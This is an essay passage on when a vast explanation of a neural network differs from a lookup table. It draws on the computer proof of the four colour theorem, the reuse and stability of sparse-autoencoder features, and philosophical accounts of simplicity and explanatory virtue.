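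The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, surveyable and formalisable, and that nobody can survey the computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem. He concluded that accepting it would mean allowing something like an experiment into mathematics. Secco and Pereira (2017) relate this to Wittgenstein's distinction between proofs and experiments, and think that some of the supposed problems disappear when people apply the distinction differently.

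*When is a computer proof a proof?* (2023) argues that computer proofs can meet the same three criteria. Any proof in a proof assistant, a program that checks each logical step, is already formalised. Some are also surveyable, because they use languages designed to be readable. They should be convincing too, since passing a machine's check is usually much harder than convincing a mathematician. *Four and More Colors of Mathematics* (2023) recounts how Georges Gonthier checked the four-colour proof this way in 2004.

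Gonthier's check is excellent evidence that the theorem is true, but it doesn't explain why. In the 1990s, Robin Thomas helped to write a simpler proof. It cut the number of arrangements to 633, about a third of the earlier total, which made the proof easier to check. Even so, Thomas described the result in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem* as "not yet fully understood".

A general argument connects the cases in the proof, and the same method applies to each, so the proof isn't a lookup table. A student can grasp that argument in a few minutes. But people still have to rely on the computer for each of the 633 results, and knowing one doesn't let a reader work out the next. A vast explanation of a network could be similar, with a few general principles that people understand and a great many details they can only check.

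### What would separate a large dictionary from a lookup table

Several properties might make a vast explanation better than a lookup table. The table below compares a lookup table with a large dictionary of features on five of them.

| Property | Lookup table | Large dictionary of features |
|---|---|---|
| The same parts recur | No | Yes, but many recur rarely |
| Parts keep their meaning | Yes, since each is used once | For some parts, so far |
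| The selection rule is short | Yes: find the matching entry | No |
| Parts are organised into levels | Possibly, with an index | Partly, in nested dictionaries |
| It works on new cases | Only if it already lists them | Yes, with some error |

A lookup table can have three of these properties, so none of those three is sufficient by itself.

Reuse is the clearest difference. If an explanation covers N inputs, each component is active on an average of

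N × average per-input count ÷ total count

inputs. For Haiku's transcoder, that is about eight uses per feature over a million tokens and 7,800 over a billion. For a lookup table it is always one, because the table grows with the data. However, a reader goes through text much more slowly than a computer. With about eight uses per million tokens, a person who learns a feature may have to read about a novel's worth of text before it is useful again.

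How much a reader can understand after learning a small share of the parts depends on whether a few parts are far more common than the rest. Languages are learnable partly because the thousand most common words make up most of any ordinary text, so beginners can understand a good deal before they know the rare words. A thousand Haiku features of average frequency would account for only one in 30,000 of the features active on a token. The thousand most common features would account for more, and researchers could help readers by reporting how much.

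To give understanding, the pieces of an explanation must both be reused across inputs and have a stable meaning. Any list of 768 activations is a weighted sum of 768 fixed directions, one for each position in the list. These directions form a small dictionary that is reused on every input, but it explains nothing if the reader can't tell what the directions mean. An entry in a lookup table has a stable meaning, but only because it applies to a single input and is never reused.

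The length of the selection rule is a poor test by itself. "Find the matching entry" is about as short as a rule can be, but it works only because there is an entry for every input. In Rudin's arrest model, the rule "take the first line that fits" is valuable because it selects among only four lines that apply to thousands of people. A short rule therefore counts in an explanation's favour only if there are far fewer parts than cases.

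Levels can also be uninformative. They help if what people learn at the top lets them infer something about the parts below. A phone book sorts names by first letter, then by second, but a reader who knows that a name starts with M can infer nothing about the number. A lawyer who knows that a section of a legal code belongs to the part on inheritance tax can infer a good deal about what it probably says. Similarly, a general feature for punctuation is useful if commas, periods and question marks have similar effects in the model, and is only a label if they don't.

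Success on new cases is the easiest property to measure, and the test is whether someone who has studied the explanation can predict what the model will do on a new input before running it. An SAE can describe activations from text it has never processed, and the original network can also handle new text, but neither shows that a person understands anything. People can make such predictions from Rudin's four lines but not from a feature dictionary alone, which is why the other properties matter so much.

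### Simplicity and truth

Ayonrinde and Jaburi, whose *Evaluating Explanations* recommends compact proofs, don't reduce the quality of an explanation to a single count. Their framework draws on four views of what makes an explanation good:

- The Bayesian view asks how plausible an explanation was to begin with and how well it predicts the evidence.
- Thomas Kuhn's view includes accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness, which means leading to new discoveries.
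- David Deutsch's view prefers explanations that are hard to vary, because changing one detail would ruin the rest.
- The nomological view looks for general laws.

A complete lookup table is perfectly accurate but has few of the other virtues of a good explanation. It is also as easy to vary as an explanation can be, since someone could change any entry without changing the others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that the field needs a clear definition of simplicity and more work on explanations that unify different findings. The definition matters because per-input sparsity and global sparsity can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

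Even with a good definition, a simple explanation needn't be true. Friedman says that a world with fewer independent facts is easier to comprehend, other things being equal, but he doesn't say that our world has few. Wilkenfeld's main defence of short descriptions is practical. In one example with 22 data points, a simple curve with some error predicts future data better than a tenth-degree polynomial that follows the points more closely, because the polynomial also fits the noise. But Wilkenfeld concedes that the polynomial gives more understanding to someone who cares only about those 22 points.

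That defence assumes that the data have a simple underlying pattern, and some systems don't. Creel describes how climate modellers add "kludges", local fixes that make a model work but have no basis in theory. These fixes can change the algorithm that the model seems to follow. Training rewards accurate predictions, not simplicity, so a network could contain many kludges. In the one-layer model that Turner and colleagues studied, nearly half the sampled connections lowered the loss, although most were hard to interpret. A short description that left them out would be easier to understand but would misdescribe the network. Researchers therefore still have to test a short explanation against the network, and long explanations may be correct even when they are the only ones found.
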